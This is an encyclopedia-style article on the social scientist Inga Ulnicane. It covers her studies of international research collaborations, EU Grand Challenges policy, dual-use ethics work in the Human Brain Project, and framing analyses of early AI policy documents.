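# Inga Ulnicane: career and research on science, technology and AI policy

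## Career and early research on science policy

Inga Ulnicane is a social scientist who studies how governments and international bodies justify and govern new technologies. She is an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches artificial intelligence. Much of her recent writing concerns AI policy and who holds power over it. Before that, she spent years studying how far funders can direct research without harming it, an older question in science policy.

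### Posts and degrees

Ulnicane's earliest known employers are the University of Latvia and the Latvian Academy of Sciences. She then worked at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, the University of Vienna, De Montfort University in Leicester and the University of Birmingham before moving to Cambridge. *Dr Inga Ulnicane*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists these employers but gives no dates for any post and no job titles for the earlier ones. She has also been a visiting researcher at Melbourne, Manchester and Georgia Tech.

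Ulnicane's doctoral work at Twente, *Influence of institute governance on international research collaboration* (Ulnicane-Ozolina, 2013), worked towards a theory of how the way a research institute is run affects its scientists' partnerships abroad. WTMC, the Dutch graduate school for the study of science and technology in society, lists it under the date 21 June 2013. By early 2015 she was at Vienna's Institute for European Integration Research, where she wrote *Broadening Aims and Building Support in Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (2015), a history of the European Union's attempt to join up its national research systems. She was a research fellow at Birmingham, according to the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR). Her public profiles do not list earlier degrees or the years in which she joined De Montfort, Birmingham and Cambridge.

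Ulnicane has also worked outside the university, writing commissioned studies for the European Parliament and the European Commission. The author's note to *Grand societal global challenges*, a blog post from her Vienna years, mentions one for the Parliament on European research integration and the circulation of knowledge. At that time she was a convenor of an ECPR group on the politics of higher education, research and innovation, which had more than 170 members. She later sat on the steering committee of the ECPR's group on Knowledge Politics and Policies. She chaired the working group on dual use in the Human Brain Project, a large EU research collaboration. On Bluesky she describes herself as an associate editor of the journal *Evidence & Policy*.

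### Policy frames and emerging technologies

Ulnicane usually analyses policy through frames, which are stories in policy debate about what the problem is and how to fix it. She takes the concept from the policy scholars Rein and Schön. In their account, a frame combines facts, values, theories and interests, and people use it to make sense of a situation too messy to act on directly. Frames develop through interactions among individuals, interest groups and institutions, and people can use them strategically, for instance to get an issue onto the agenda.

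Around 2000, EU policymakers were troubled that the EU spent a smaller share of its income on research than the United States and Japan did. People who agree on the figures can still want different policies. Someone concerned with economic competition will conclude that Europe is falling behind and has to spend more, preferably through its companies, while someone concerned with public need will care less about the total than about what the money buys.

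The political theorist Carol Bacchi asks what such a story leaves unsaid. Any proposed remedy implies a diagnosis, so a reader can infer the diagnosis from the remedy and then look for what that diagnosis treats as unproblematic. For example, a target for research spending implies that the problem is too little research, but it doesn't address whom the research serves.

Frames matter most when facts are scarce, as they are with emerging technologies, which are new and fast-growing, with large expected effects and an uncertain future. Governments have to decide on funding and rules before anyone knows what these technologies will do, so they rely largely on expectations. Ulnicane has worked on three emerging technologies: nanotechnology, neurotechnology and AI. Her closest study of how scientists collaborate used cases from nanoscience, which needs chemists, physicists and biologists in the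 same project.

### Why research collaborations last

Ulnicane's *International research collaborations* reports that scientists criticise partnerships shaped by funders as "arranged marriages", "forced marriages" and "artificial networks" that exist only because funding required them. Michael Polanyi's theory of science supports such criticism. The chemist and philosopher argued in 1962 that science advances most efficiently when independent scientists coordinate themselves, and that central direction by an authority would bring progress nearly to a standstill. Several later studies of international collaboration supported his view. They found that researchers form productive networks for their own reasons, and that officials do best to encourage them without interfering.

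Ulnicane studied international research collaborations by following them over time. Her 2015 article "Why do international research collaborations last?" draws on 61 interviews and 31 visits to research institutes in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom, along with publications, project records and CVs. She defines a collaboration as joint research with a shared aim among scientists at public institutes in different countries, whether or not a joint grant funds it. This definition includes the many cross-border collaborations that are missing from lists of funded projects and can be traced only through papers with authors in two countries.

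Her model of the process has four parts. A collaboration begins when scientists settle on partners and a topic, for scientific, institutional or social reasons. It can then run informally, on money the groups already have, or formally, under a joint external grant, and many collaborations switch between the two. It produces results such as papers, trained researchers and plans for the next project. These results feed back into the choice of partners and topics, which keeps the collaboration going. For example, a doctoral student trained jointly by two groups knows both laboratories and can think of experiments that need both. If she later gets a job at a third institute, that institute may join. Collaborations continue because the people in them already know each other's work, and new topics and partners renew them.

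For a 2021 follow-up study, Ulnicane chose two nanoscience collaborations that looked like opposites, one that scientists had organised themselves and one that had developed around an EU grant. She interviewed 17 people, visited the laboratories and used process tracing, reconstructing each collaboration's history step by step from several kinds of record.

The informal collaboration began when a young engineer asked to do a PhD at a research institute abroad. The institute was not a university and could not award the degree, so he registered in his home country and a professor from each side supervised him. This brought two groups together, and a former postdoc who had found a permanent job elsewhere brought in a third. For more than ten years the groups held a seminar of two or three days at least once a year, sent students to each other's laboratories, and shared at least five PhD students.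 They paid for this from their own budgets and wrote no reports, but they had no money to expand. After the seminars stopped, a younger generation of group leaders applied to the Framework Programme, the EU's main research fund, and won two grants of about €3 million each and a small one for exchanges. Some of the new partners proved unreliable, and the core group planned its second project so that it could deliver the main results alone if necessary.

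In the other case the grant came first. A postdoc had an idea that needed more techniques than his own institute could offer. He listed them, searched the internet for laboratories that had them, and phoned people he did not know. This led to a four-year project with eight institutes in six countries and about €3 million in funding. He had chosen a funding scheme without fixed topics, so he could keep his own subject, but he felt less free in choosing partners. He believed that the EU's rules favoured a spread of countries and the inclusion of women, and that following them lowered the scientific quality. He had invited partners to do chemistry that his own institute could have done, though he admitted that other groups bring in new things. One of his colleagues thought the network worked well because its founders had not asked their friends to join.

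Most of the grant's conditions, such as regular meetings, training and work across disciplines, matched what the informal group had done on its own initiative. The meetings took place every six months. One student thought her partners might have needed seven presentations to understand her work, and a group of strangers probably wouldn't have attended that many unless they had to.

Ulnicane concludes from this that self-organisation and steering can strengthen each other. Scientists' own networks leave them free to choose their topics and partners, while funders provide the means to grow and push scientists towards colleagues they would not have picked. She thinks this push is valuable in itself, because researchers left to choose tend to choose people like themselves, forming "old boys' networks" that exclude women and people of other ethnic origins.

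The two histories show that steering does not always ruin research. They are less useful for testing the weaker claim, probably held by most scientists, that steering does more harm than good overall. Both collaborations succeeded, and without a failed one for comparison, nobody can tell how often prescribed partnerships collapse or whether the postdoc would have done better science with the smaller network he said he needed. His scheme also let him choose his topic, so it was a fairly mild case of steering. Ulnicane asked for tests on a larger sample from other disciplines, countries and funding schemes.

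### Old ideas in the European Research Area

The dispute over who directs science is also part of EU research policy. In January 2000 the European Commission proposed a European Research Area, a plan to coordinate national research systems and let researchers and knowledge move freely between them. Ulnicane traced the plan through its main official documents up to 2014 and compared their ideas with those that had guided science policy since the Second World War.

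She divides the older ideas by period. In the 1940s, when science policy became a field of its own, people argued about the purposes of science. The scientist John Bernal had written in 1939 that science must serve human needs. In his 1945 report in the United States, Vannevar Bush promised that basic research, if left free, would in time lead to new products, and Polanyi later answered Bernal by defending scientific freedom. Economic aims became prominent in the 1970s, when governments backed "national champions" in industries such as computing. By the 1990s people talked about innovation and about links between universities, companies and the state, but rather little about what the links were for. Each period kept most of the ideas of the one before, so the Commission had many to choose from.

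The European Research Area began with economic aims. Its founding document of 2000 listed seven lines of action and never defined the area, but clearly justified it on the grounds that Europe lagged behind the United States and Japan. Two months later EU leaders adopted the Lisbon strategy, which aimed to make the Union the world's most competitive knowledge economy within ten years. In 2002 they set a target of three per cent of GDP for research and development, with two thirds of it to come from the private sector. The same year the Commission complained that member states were not participating enough, and a 2005 review found limited progress on the Lisbon goals.

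From 2007 the Commission brought in other arguments and held a public consultation that drew in governments and research organisations. The new European Research Council began to fund projects that scientists proposed and other scientists judged. This revived Polanyi's idea of scientific freedom under the newer names of "excellence" and "frontier research", and it pleased researchers who had found the Framework Programme too applied and too controlled from above. Bernal's idea of the social function of science returned as Grand Challenges. In 2008 a group of experts advising the Commission wrote that Grand Challenges would "capture public and political imagination" and raise support for the European Research Area. By 2013 six organisations of universities, funders and research institutes had signed a joint declaration with the Commission to help build it.

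The experts' advice is Ulnicane's best evidence that old ideas won new support, because in it the experts explained why they recommended an idea. The rest of the case relies on resemblance and timing. Bernal's argument resembles the Commission's, but official documents cannot show that anyone in Brussels was thinking of Bernal. The organisations that signed may have done so because the Commission had offered them a part in the work, regardless of the language it used.

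Ulnicane also saw a drawback to the broad support. The Commission described excellent science, societal challenges and competitiveness as "mutually reinforcing", but she found little explanation of how this would work. A grant for curiosity-driven research does not obviously help a project on energy supply, or vice versa.

### Grand Challenges: new paradigm or old ideas?

In 2016, Ulnicane wrote a separate article on Grand Challenges, which are large societal problems, such as climate change or disease, that governments and funders set as goals for research and innovation. She traces their history back to 1900, when the mathematician David Hilbert presented 23 unsolved problems that influenced mathematics for the rest of the century. Bill Gates cited Hilbert's example in 2003, when he announced Grand Challenges in Global Health, a research programme on diseases that affect people in developing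 countries.

Tracing grand challenges back to Hilbert's problems is a little flattering. Hilbert's problems mattered mainly to mathematicians and a proof was enough to settle one, whereas tackling a disease in a poor country also involves clinics, prices and governments. Hicks (2016), in *Grand Challenges in US science policy attempt policy innovation*, finds a more practical origin for the American use of the term. Advocates of high-performance computing wanted funding, and Congress put the phrase into the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. Ulnicane's chronology includes a 1988 speech on "grand challenges to computational science", so the two accounts are compatible, though they differ in which origin they put first.

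After 2003 the idea spread quickly. University College London and Princeton started Grand Challenges initiatives in 2007, and the US National Academy of Engineering published a list of 14 in 2008. The Lund Declaration, issued at a conference in July 2009 during Sweden's presidency of the Council, was the decisive step in the EU. It called for European research to move beyond "rigid thematic approaches" and set its priorities around problems such as global warming, ageing, pandemics and supplies of energy, water and food. Ulnicane connects the timing with the economic crisis, when research needed new justification and governments wanted to present it as a source of growth. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014, gave societal challenges the largest share of its budget, about €30 billion of the nearly €80 billion planned. This funding covered seven broad areas, from health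 and food to transport and security.

Ulnicane thinks that the individual elements are old. Bernal had already demanded that science meet human needs, and the "triple helix" model had covered cooperation between universities, industry and government. Another idea of the 1990s, "Mode 2", held that researchers increasingly produce knowledge where people apply it, across disciplines and with some accountability to society. Universities had been talking about a "third mission" beyond teaching and research, and scientists had worked across borders for much longer. She finds the combination new, with very different partners working across all these boundaries at once on a global, real-life problem. She adds that somebody has to decide which problems count as real-life ones, and that people's real lives differ a good deal.

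Ulnicane left open whether the new mixture amounts to a new policy paradigm or whether Grand Challenges are a fashion, as "Big Science" was in the 1960s. She used the political scientist Peter Hall's definition, in which a policy paradigm sets the goals of policy and the instruments for reaching them, and defines the kind of problem policy is meant to solve. To settle the question, she wanted a systematic comparison of earlier and recent policies. It would examine whether the ranking of goals had changed, whether new instruments had followed, whether governments had dropped any old policies, and whether they now defined, carried out and evaluated policy in radically different ways.

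She borrowed the notion of fashions in science policy from Arie Rip of Twente, who also co-wrote a strong statement of the opposite view. In *The challenge of addressing Grand Challenges*, Kuhlmann and Rip (2014) argue that these challenges differ in kind from the usual concerns of research policy. They see the challenges as open-ended missions and argue that a government misunderstands them if it treats them as one more priority with its own budget line. The argument is persuasive as a view of what policy should become, but it is weaker as evidence that policy has already changed, since Kuhlmann and Rip acknowledge that governments sometimes do treat Grand Challenges as funding priorities.

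Horizon 2020 gives mixed evidence on Ulnicane's questions. The €30 billion suggests that the ranking of goals had changed, but the older aims of excellent science and industrial leadership remained as the programme's other two priorities. A budget also shows only how officials labelled the money, which may not reflect the research that followed. Välikangas's *The uses of grand challenges in research policy and university management* (2022) provides evidence on this from universities. University leaders and project heads found the term useful when designing projects because its flexibility helped them talk to policy-makers, funders and local companies. It helped them less later on, when other targets took over, above all the need to show academic excellence. If that pattern holds elsewhere, Grand Challenges changed how researchers apply for money more than how others judge their work, which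 is closer to Ulnicane's recombination of old ideas than to a paradigm in Hall's sense.

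## Responsible innovation in the Human Brain Project

Ulnicane had examined how other people steer research in her studies of collaborations and Grand Challenges. In December 2017 she began helping to steer it, as one of the social scientists in the Human Brain Project. They worked alongside neuroscientists and engineers and tried to get them to consider social needs and risks in their decisions.

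### The project and its ethics team

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and combined neuroscience, medicine and computing. The EU paid about €400 million, and some 500 researchers and engineers took part at more than 100 universities, institutes and hospitals in about 20 countries. Ulnicane (2020) recounts in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* that the European Commission promised a facility for building the most detailed model of the brain, and eventually personalised treatment of neurological diseases. An early public controversy followed. Stahl and Bitsch (2023) write in *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* that the project then reformed its leadership and clarified its scientific direction. The project left behind EBRAINS, a digital infrastructure that gives researchers brain data and computing services.

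The Human Brain Project reported in 2023 that about 5% of its budget, or roughly €20 million, went to the social sciences and humanities. King's College London ran the work on possible futures, Uppsala University did much of the philosophy, and the Danish Board of Technology ran the public consultations. De Montfort's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where Ulnicane worked, handled much of the day-to-day ethics management. Bernd Stahl, from the centre, was the project's ethics director, and his colleague Simisola Akintoye, a lawyer, was its data protection officer. *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (Stahl, Akintoye et al., 2021), the team's retrospective, had 16 authors, half of whom belonged to the centre.

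### Responsible Innovation in practice

The team worked within Responsible Innovation, an approach that steers research towards social needs while it is under way. EU projects call it Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). Its supporters want to start steering early because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. At first nobody can tell what a technology will do to society, and by the time the harm is visible, society depends on the technology too much to change it easily.

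Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four dimensions of responsible innovation in 2013: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. A British research funder turned these into four instructions (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), which the project adopted.

Anticipation means thinking through what research might lead to. The Foresight Lab at King's wrote scenarios of how brain science could develop and shared them with the scientists. Reflexivity means examining one's own aims and assumptions. Philosophers worked with neuroscientists on the concepts they used, such as consciousness. Inclusion means involving people from outside the laboratory. In its first seven years, the project held three large rounds of public engagement across Europe with more than 3,300 citizens.

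Responsiveness means acting on the results of the other work, and the team found this particularly hard. It relied mainly on Ethics Rapporteurs. Each part of the project appointed one from among its own researchers, engineers and managers. Every year, each rapporteur wrote a page on the ethical issues in their part of the project and discussed it with their managers, the ethics team and an independent advisory board.

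### The civilian/military line

Brain research raises dual-use questions because a method for detecting or changing what people think and feel can be used to treat patients, but also to interrogate or manipulate people. Computing modelled on the brain raises similar questions, since image analysis and robotics have uses in hospitals and in weapons. Ienca, Jotterand and Elger (2018), in *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse*, conclude that the problem is inherent to neuroscience. The US defence research agency DARPA openly funds part of the American brain initiative to develop military neurotechnology. EU rules required the Human Brain Project to keep an "exclusive focus on civil applications".

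In a 2020 chapter, Ulnicane explains why this rule is hard to apply. The EU took its definition of dual use from export controls, which cover goods, software and technologies that are normally civilian but might have military applications. Scientists doing basic research have no such goods to export, so they can easily conclude that dual use doesn't concern them. The definition also overlooks harm from civilian users, such as a government that manipulates its own citizens.

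Civilian and military research are also hard to separate in practice. Military partners could join a project as long as the research was civilian, and in the mid-1990s the Commission acknowledged that half the projects it funded had a strong dual-use dimension. The EU has since created a separate defence fund, and Ulnicane asks how a laboratory with both civilian and defence funding would keep the two kinds of work apart. The EU's ethics form was a little better than its definition, though, because it also included a question about whether anyone could misuse the results for unethical purposes.

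The ethics team began work on an alternative in 2015 and published it in December 2018 as an Opinion, its name for a joint report with recommendations. Ulnicane co-wrote it. The Opinion replaced the civilian/military test with "dual use of concern", which covers political, security, intelligence and military uses. Research is of concern if such uses could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being, or if those doing it proceed "without responsible regard to such potential uses". The Opinion recommended that the project set conditions for working with institutions that take military money. It also recommended that the EU look beyond researchers' intentions and create an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential uses in these four areas.

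In 2018, four of Ulnicane's project colleagues argued in a magazine article for widening the concept of dual use. Two outside specialists replied with reservations in *Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. One, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to separate two meanings of the term: whether a technology crosses from civilian to military use, which is mainly a strategic question, and whether it does good or harm, which is a moral one. A drug that treats traumatised soldiers, for example, is both military and beneficial. The other, an arms control researcher at Bradford, accepted more precise terms for political and intelligence uses but thought that dropping "dual use" for chemical and biological weapons would only cause confusion.

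The Opinion can deal with the case of the soldiers because its criterion is harm and the drug causes none. Its breadth is a bigger difficulty, since almost any result in brain science has some conceivable harmful use. The Opinion acknowledges that people will go on debating which research is of concern.

### The Dual Use Working Group

The project's directorate set up a Dual Use Working Group in December 2018 to follow up on the Opinion. Ulnicane was co-chairing it when she wrote her 2020 chapter, and the Danish Board of Technology's programme for a February 2023 conference, *The Future of Responsible Brain Research*, lists her as chair. Its members came from every part of the project, and most were Ethics Rapporteurs. About 15 people usually met online for an hour every two months.

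Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023) describe this work in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, an article in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. The group added dual use to the rapporteurs' annual page and kept revising a shared document of definitions and questions it had written to help them. Rapporteurs could choose how to look for problems. Some surveyed their colleagues, and others raised the matter at meetings or did most of the thinking themselves. The survey results were sometimes disappointing, because people who took dual use to mean military use predictably answered that they had none. Other researchers said that harm was very unlikely, or that anything can be misused. Some may also have kept quiet because they feared that admitting a problem would affect their research.

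Two earlier workshops, in 2017 and 2018, examined the issues in more depth. The ethics team picked laboratories whose research was more likely to raise concerns and invited about 20 people, mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers. Participants first discussed a draft of the Opinion, then worked through invented scenarios that the team had prepared with members of the laboratory. The scientists suggested making the scenarios resemble science fiction. They were close enough to the participants' own work to provoke them, but strange enough that nobody had to defend a real experiment. Many participants worried that the project was building an open infrastructure without being sure who would use it or for what, a conflict it never fully resolved.

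The workshops took too much time to repeat in more than 100 laboratories, so the team also recorded online lectures and taught at student conferences. Some of the young researchers there admitted that they had never considered how anyone might misuse their work.

From this experience, Ulnicane and her co-authors argue that Responsible Innovation has to go beyond legal compliance, which requires research and practice to inform each other. They also found that the four dimensions work badly as consecutive stages. In the workshops, for instance, the same conversation served to anticipate misuse, reflect on it and engage the scientists, and it changed the draft under discussion. They also want room for experiment, so the group turned down requests for a checklist. They think nobody can list the concerns in advance when research is at such an early stage.

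That is a good reason to keep talking, but it doesn't settle what should happen when somebody raises a serious concern. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues for proportionate responses, with stronger oversight or constraint where the risk is greater. It also warns that using dual use as an accusation silences researchers, which supports the group's effort to be a "safe space". Ulnicane and colleagues mention possible follow-up actions but describe no threshold for moving from discussion to restriction. The group had six hours of meetings a year, which is not much for a project of this size, and they concede that keeping its demands on the rapporteurs light limited the depth of its work.

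Another EU-funded project asked the group for training and advice. The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) includes the group as an example under safety and security. The toolkit helps governments apply an international recommendation on neurotechnology that 39 countries have adopted. Its entry dates the group to 2013–2023 and credits it with the Opinion, although the ethics team wrote the Opinion before the group existed. The inclusion shows that the OECD considered the model worth copying, but it is little evidence of whether the model made anyone safer.

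### Sex and gender

The team also studied how the project itself dealt with its shortage of women. In *Intersectional observations of the Human Brain Project's approach to sex and gender*, Fothergill, Knight, Stahl and Ulnicane (2019) used the idea of intersectionality, which holds that gender, race, class and other characteristics shape one another, so policies designed for "women" in general may miss many of them.

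In the project's directory, they counted 141 men and 23 women (14%) among the leaders who were not managers. Of the 16 subproject managers, 11 were women. The authors call this pattern typical and say it benefits men's research careers because women take on more of the administration.

Fothergill and colleagues were more critical of the project's gender equality policy than of its gender figures. The policy followed the wording of Horizon 2020 and justified equality largely by its economic value. Horizon 2020 treated gender as two categories, confused it with biological sex and did not mention race, class or disability. The researchers feared that such a policy would mainly help women who were already well placed.

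They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They did not receive the project's 2017 survey of its members on gender, or its methodology, and they could not get the gender action plan they wanted to analyse. They relied on policy documents, advertisements and what they saw at a conference and a workshop in March 2018. The project's management was then responsible for gender issues, so even the project's own ethics researchers were partly outsiders on the subject.

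In *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*, an anthology edited by Bitsch (2023), Karin Grasenick and Pilar Flores Romero report that women's share of the project's scientific leadership positions rose from 16% in September 2017 to 36% in January 2022. They credit the project's equality programme, which included mentoring and a committee on diversity. But the project also reorganised its 12 subprojects into nine work packages in 2020, which probably changed who held the leading posts. The figures cover only gender, so they cannot show whether the project met the 2019 criticism.

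### Influence from the inside

Embedding social scientists in a project gives them knowledge that an outside reviewer would lack. The ethics team knew which laboratories to approach and could write scenarios that scientists recognised. Looking back on more than eight years, Stahl and colleagues also report that the team had some influence on the project's leaders. Scientists on the governing bodies proposed the Dual Use Working Group themselves, and after a later Opinion on AI they suggested a wider collaboration on the issues it raised.

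The same retrospective reports that some scientists regarded time spent on social questions as a distraction, and that some questioned the team's right to make recommendations to the project at all. Legal duties tended to crowd out everything else. When the EU's new data protection law came into force, the project responded at once by finding resources for a data protection officer, but no such law required it to address broader questions. The team struggled to trace what became of the recommendations from its public consultations. It could count papers, workshops and ethics approvals, but it had trouble finding evidence of the change in research culture that Responsible Innovation is supposed to bring.

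On dual use, Ulnicane and colleagues report that the laboratories in the workshops changed how they described the implications of their research, but give no example of an experiment being dropped or redesigned. The discussions may have influenced later choices in ways nobody recorded. Still, there is clearer evidence here that the team changed what some scientists thought about than that it changed their research.

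Nearly all of this evidence comes from people the project paid to do the work. They have been fairly candid about their failures, and Fothergill and colleagues list their own funding as a limitation. They also write that they were anxious not to alienate their colleagues, which is a drawback of studying a project from within. The workshops were confidential, which probably helped people speak freely but also means outsiders cannot check what changed. Outside praise has been limited in scope. Ienca and his co-authors called one of the project's webinars "a first promising step" towards raising awareness. A stronger test would need independent interviews, including with scientists who disliked the ethics team, and a comparison with similar laboratories that never held a workshop.

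The team also had to plan for the end of its funding. Stahl and colleagues proposed "responsibility by design", which meant building these practices into the technology and organisation of EBRAINS from the start. Because the law requires data protection and research ethics, and EBRAINS would depend on member states for its core funding, they expected these two to be easier to carry over than foresight or public engagement.

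## What AI policy can learn from earlier technologies

While Ulnicane was working on the Human Brain Project, governments in Europe and North America were publishing their first AI strategies. She and her colleagues at De Montfort collected these documents and compared them with existing research on governing new technologies. Many of the worries about AI looked familiar to them from nanotechnology, the life sciences and computing, and they thought policymakers were making little use of that experience.

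### The 49 documents

The collection covers 49 documents from 2016, when the first AI policy papers came out, to the end of 2018. According to *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, each document had to have AI in its title or summary and deal with AI policy as a whole, rather than with one field such as health or jobs. It also had to address policy at national level or above and stand on its own, which ruled out replies to public consultations. The team left out ethics guidelines, which other researchers had already studied. There is no central database of policy documents, so they followed the debates, searched four websites and traced references from one document to the next.

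They limited the collection to the EU, the United States and international bodies from these regions, and to texts available in English. The writers include governments, parliamentary committees, think tanks, trade unions and consultancies. The collection leans towards Britain, since at least 13 of the 49 documents come from British bodies, five of them from a single parliamentary group.

Six team members coded the documents, marking passages by topic, and met regularly to compare results. They did not report how often they agreed. They quote typical passages without counting how many documents contain each idea, so readers can see which ideas appeared but not how common they were. The newest documents predate ChatGPT by nearly four years and the EU's proposal for an AI Act by more than two, so they are a record of early AI policy and a poor guide to what governments think in 2026.

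### A more active state

These documents often used the word "governance" but rarely defined it. Ulnicane and colleagues use it to mean the ways state and non-state actors coordinate to deal with matters of public concern. They treated governance as a policy frame, so they looked for a problem and a remedy.

The problem was control by a few large companies. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wrote in 2017 that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development, including data and expertise. The proposed remedy was a more active state and wide public engagement.

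To describe that remedy, the team borrowed a scheme from Susana Borrás and Jakob Edler, two scholars of innovation policy. The scheme sorts governance into four modes, based on whether the state or somebody else drives change and whether a few actors dominate. In *The Roles of the State in the Governance of Socio-Technical Systems' Transformation* (2020), Borrás and Edler illustrate each mode with one technology and describe what the state did in that case.

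| Mode | Who drives change | Do a few actors dominate? | Example | Roles of the state in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | State | Yes | Nuclear power | Moderator, promoter, initiator, guarantor, watchdog |
| Primus inter pares (first among equals) | State | No | Smart cities | Facilitator, lead-user, initiator, promoter, enabler of societal engagement, gatekeeper |
| Oligopoly | Non-state actors | Yes | Automated vehicles | Gatekeeper, facilitator, promoter |
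| Self-regulation | Non-state actors | No | Cryptocurrencies | Observer, warner, mitigator, opportunist |

Early AI can be described as an oligopoly. Ulnicane and her co-authors found five main roles that the writers wanted the state to play. A promoter champions the technology, and a facilitator helps others develop it. A guarantor protects people from safety and security risks. A moderator negotiates between groups that disagree, and an enabler of societal engagement involves people in the decisions.

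A 2017 report from Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI shows how the coding worked. The group wrote that "Government must set the boundaries for what AI can and cannot do" and should also "harness the opportunities and protect society from the risks". Ulnicane and her co-authors read this as the state balancing two roles, promoter of the opportunities and guarantor against the risks. That is reasonable, but another coder could have chosen "watchdog", Borrás and Edler's term for a state that makes sure others obey agreed norms. The choice matters because a government needs different powers and staff to secure safety itself than to check on companies.

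The table also suggests a difficulty that the article does not discuss. Borrás and Edler found the state acting as guarantor and moderator in nuclear power and as enabler of engagement in smart cities, and it led the change in both. With automated vehicles, where companies led, the state was only a gatekeeper, facilitator and promoter. If this holds more widely, the early AI documents asked governments to act as if they were in charge of a field that companies controlled. Borrás and Edler warn against generalising from one case per mode, though they also note that a state may lack the organisational capacity for its ambitions.

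Hopes for public engagement were high too. A House of Lords committee thought that involving all groups in society would keep AI from increasing inequality, and New York's AI Now Institute expected a more diverse field to reduce bias. Ulnicane and her co-authors found little discussion of the known difficulties: people may not agree, consultation is expensive, and groups with money and staff can capture the process to serve their own interests.

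Their example of capture is the European Commission's expert group on AI. The Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open process, but industry representatives dominated it, and few members came from civil society or universities. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, called the resulting guidelines "ethics washing", meaning that companies talk about ethics to delay or avoid binding rules. The EU still adopted binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, so the guidelines can at most have delayed them.

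### What AI is for

In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) returned to the 49 documents on her own to examine what their writers wanted AI for. She found two aims, economic growth and help with societal challenges, which usually appeared together.

The growth frame came with large forecasts. The White House cited an estimate that AI could double annual growth by 2035 in the countries studied, and the British parliamentary group cited one of £140 billion for the UK economy by 2034. The proposed measures were research funding, skilled workers and better tax rules, all of which long predate AI. Policy documents tended to treat regulation as a threat to competitiveness. The main exception was the Commission, which presented European rules as an advantage, but it was just as afraid of falling behind and warned in 2018 that "European industry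 cannot miss the train". In a blog post about her article, Ulnicane replied that European industry could take another train, and asked where it wanted to go.

The same Commission paper credited AI with helping to treat chronic diseases, cut road deaths and fight climate change. Ulnicane objects that this treats AI as a technological fix, a quick, cheap technical answer to a complex social problem. Climate change also requires political, economic and institutional changes, and nobody can guarantee success. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote the French report, and the engineers' association IEEE were more careful, and wanted studies of AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths in tackling such problems. The British government named AI itself as one of four Grand Challenges, by which it largely meant an industry that Britain could lead.

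Ulnicane set out to study a controversy between the two aims but found none. The writers mentioned both without asking whether pursuing one might hinder the other. A government with limited computing capacity, for example, may have to choose between supporting a company's new product and supporting research on a disease whose patients cannot pay. Villani came closest to the question when he called for "more energy-efficient collective growth", but he said little about what that would involve. Ulnicane had found the same gap in the Commission's plans for the European Research Area.

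She also criticises scholars who describe the newer interest in societal challenges as a "normative turn". The phrase implies that growth was a neutral, technical aim, when putting growth first is also a political choice about values.

All this is good evidence that the writers left the question out, but not that the aims conflict. A better treatment can help patients and make money, and an official can sensibly want both. Vagueness also helps when several ministries have to sign a strategy, and they may settle the trade-offs later, when they argue over budgets.

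Documents cannot show how those arguments were resolved. Ulnicane takes the idea of frames from Rein and Schön, who distinguish rhetorical frames, found in texts written to persuade or justify, from action frames, which researchers infer by observing what officials do. The De Montfort team acknowledges that it studied only rhetorical frames. A government may have promised public engagement and never held any, or had strict rules on conflicts of interest without writing anything about capture. Many of the documents came from organisations such as think tanks and consultancies, which could only make recommendations. To find out whether societal goals affected policy, researchers would have to track spending and legislation and interview the officials involved. Ulnicane asked for research on how governments carried out their AI plans.

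### Six lessons

In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) draw six lessons for AI from research on other technologies. Most of the ideas come from other scholars. The five co-authors add the selection and the argument that AI policy needs these ideas together.

Ulnicane and her co-authors want governments to share decisions with civil society and companies, because the future of an emerging technology is uncertain and many groups have a stake in it. They also want arrangements to stay flexible enough for people to learn as they go. The economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action explains why sharing decisions can go wrong, since business interests are usually better organised and funded than the public. The co-authors therefore ask for balanced and transparent participation.

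A second lesson is that the state should do more than correct market failures. If a few companies hold most of the data and expertise, a government that only corrects these failures has little influence over whom AI serves. Governments can also reduce harm, bring affected groups into the discussion and mediate between them.

The co-authors also want policy to address societal challenges instead of relying on growth and productivity. Climate change and the use of scarce resources have made growth harder to defend as the overriding goal. Policymakers who start from a social problem also have to consider the people who will use a technology, whereas traditional policy focuses on those who supply it.

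They argue for international collaboration on the grounds that AI's effects cross borders and one country's advance can benefit others, which the popular story of a global race obscures. Scientists already work across borders to combine expertise and share expensive facilities, despite the difficulties of distance and cultural differences. Diplomats and science officials can make this easier through science diplomacy, which links research policy and foreign policy.

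A Commission seminar in 2017 suggested an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The co-authors ask whether AI needs a large research facility on a single site or whether a network would suit it better. Physicists go to CERN because they need the same enormous machine, but AI researchers can use a distant computer from their own desks.

By late 2026 the EU had mostly chosen to spread its AI resources across several projects and sites. On 15 October its Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) opened an online hub where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). RAISE helps scientists use AI rather than build it. For training new models, the EU plans several large sites, and in July it invited bids for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).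 The idea of an AI CERN still has supporters. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, argues for one as a founding act for Europe, with infrastructure serving as a constitution.

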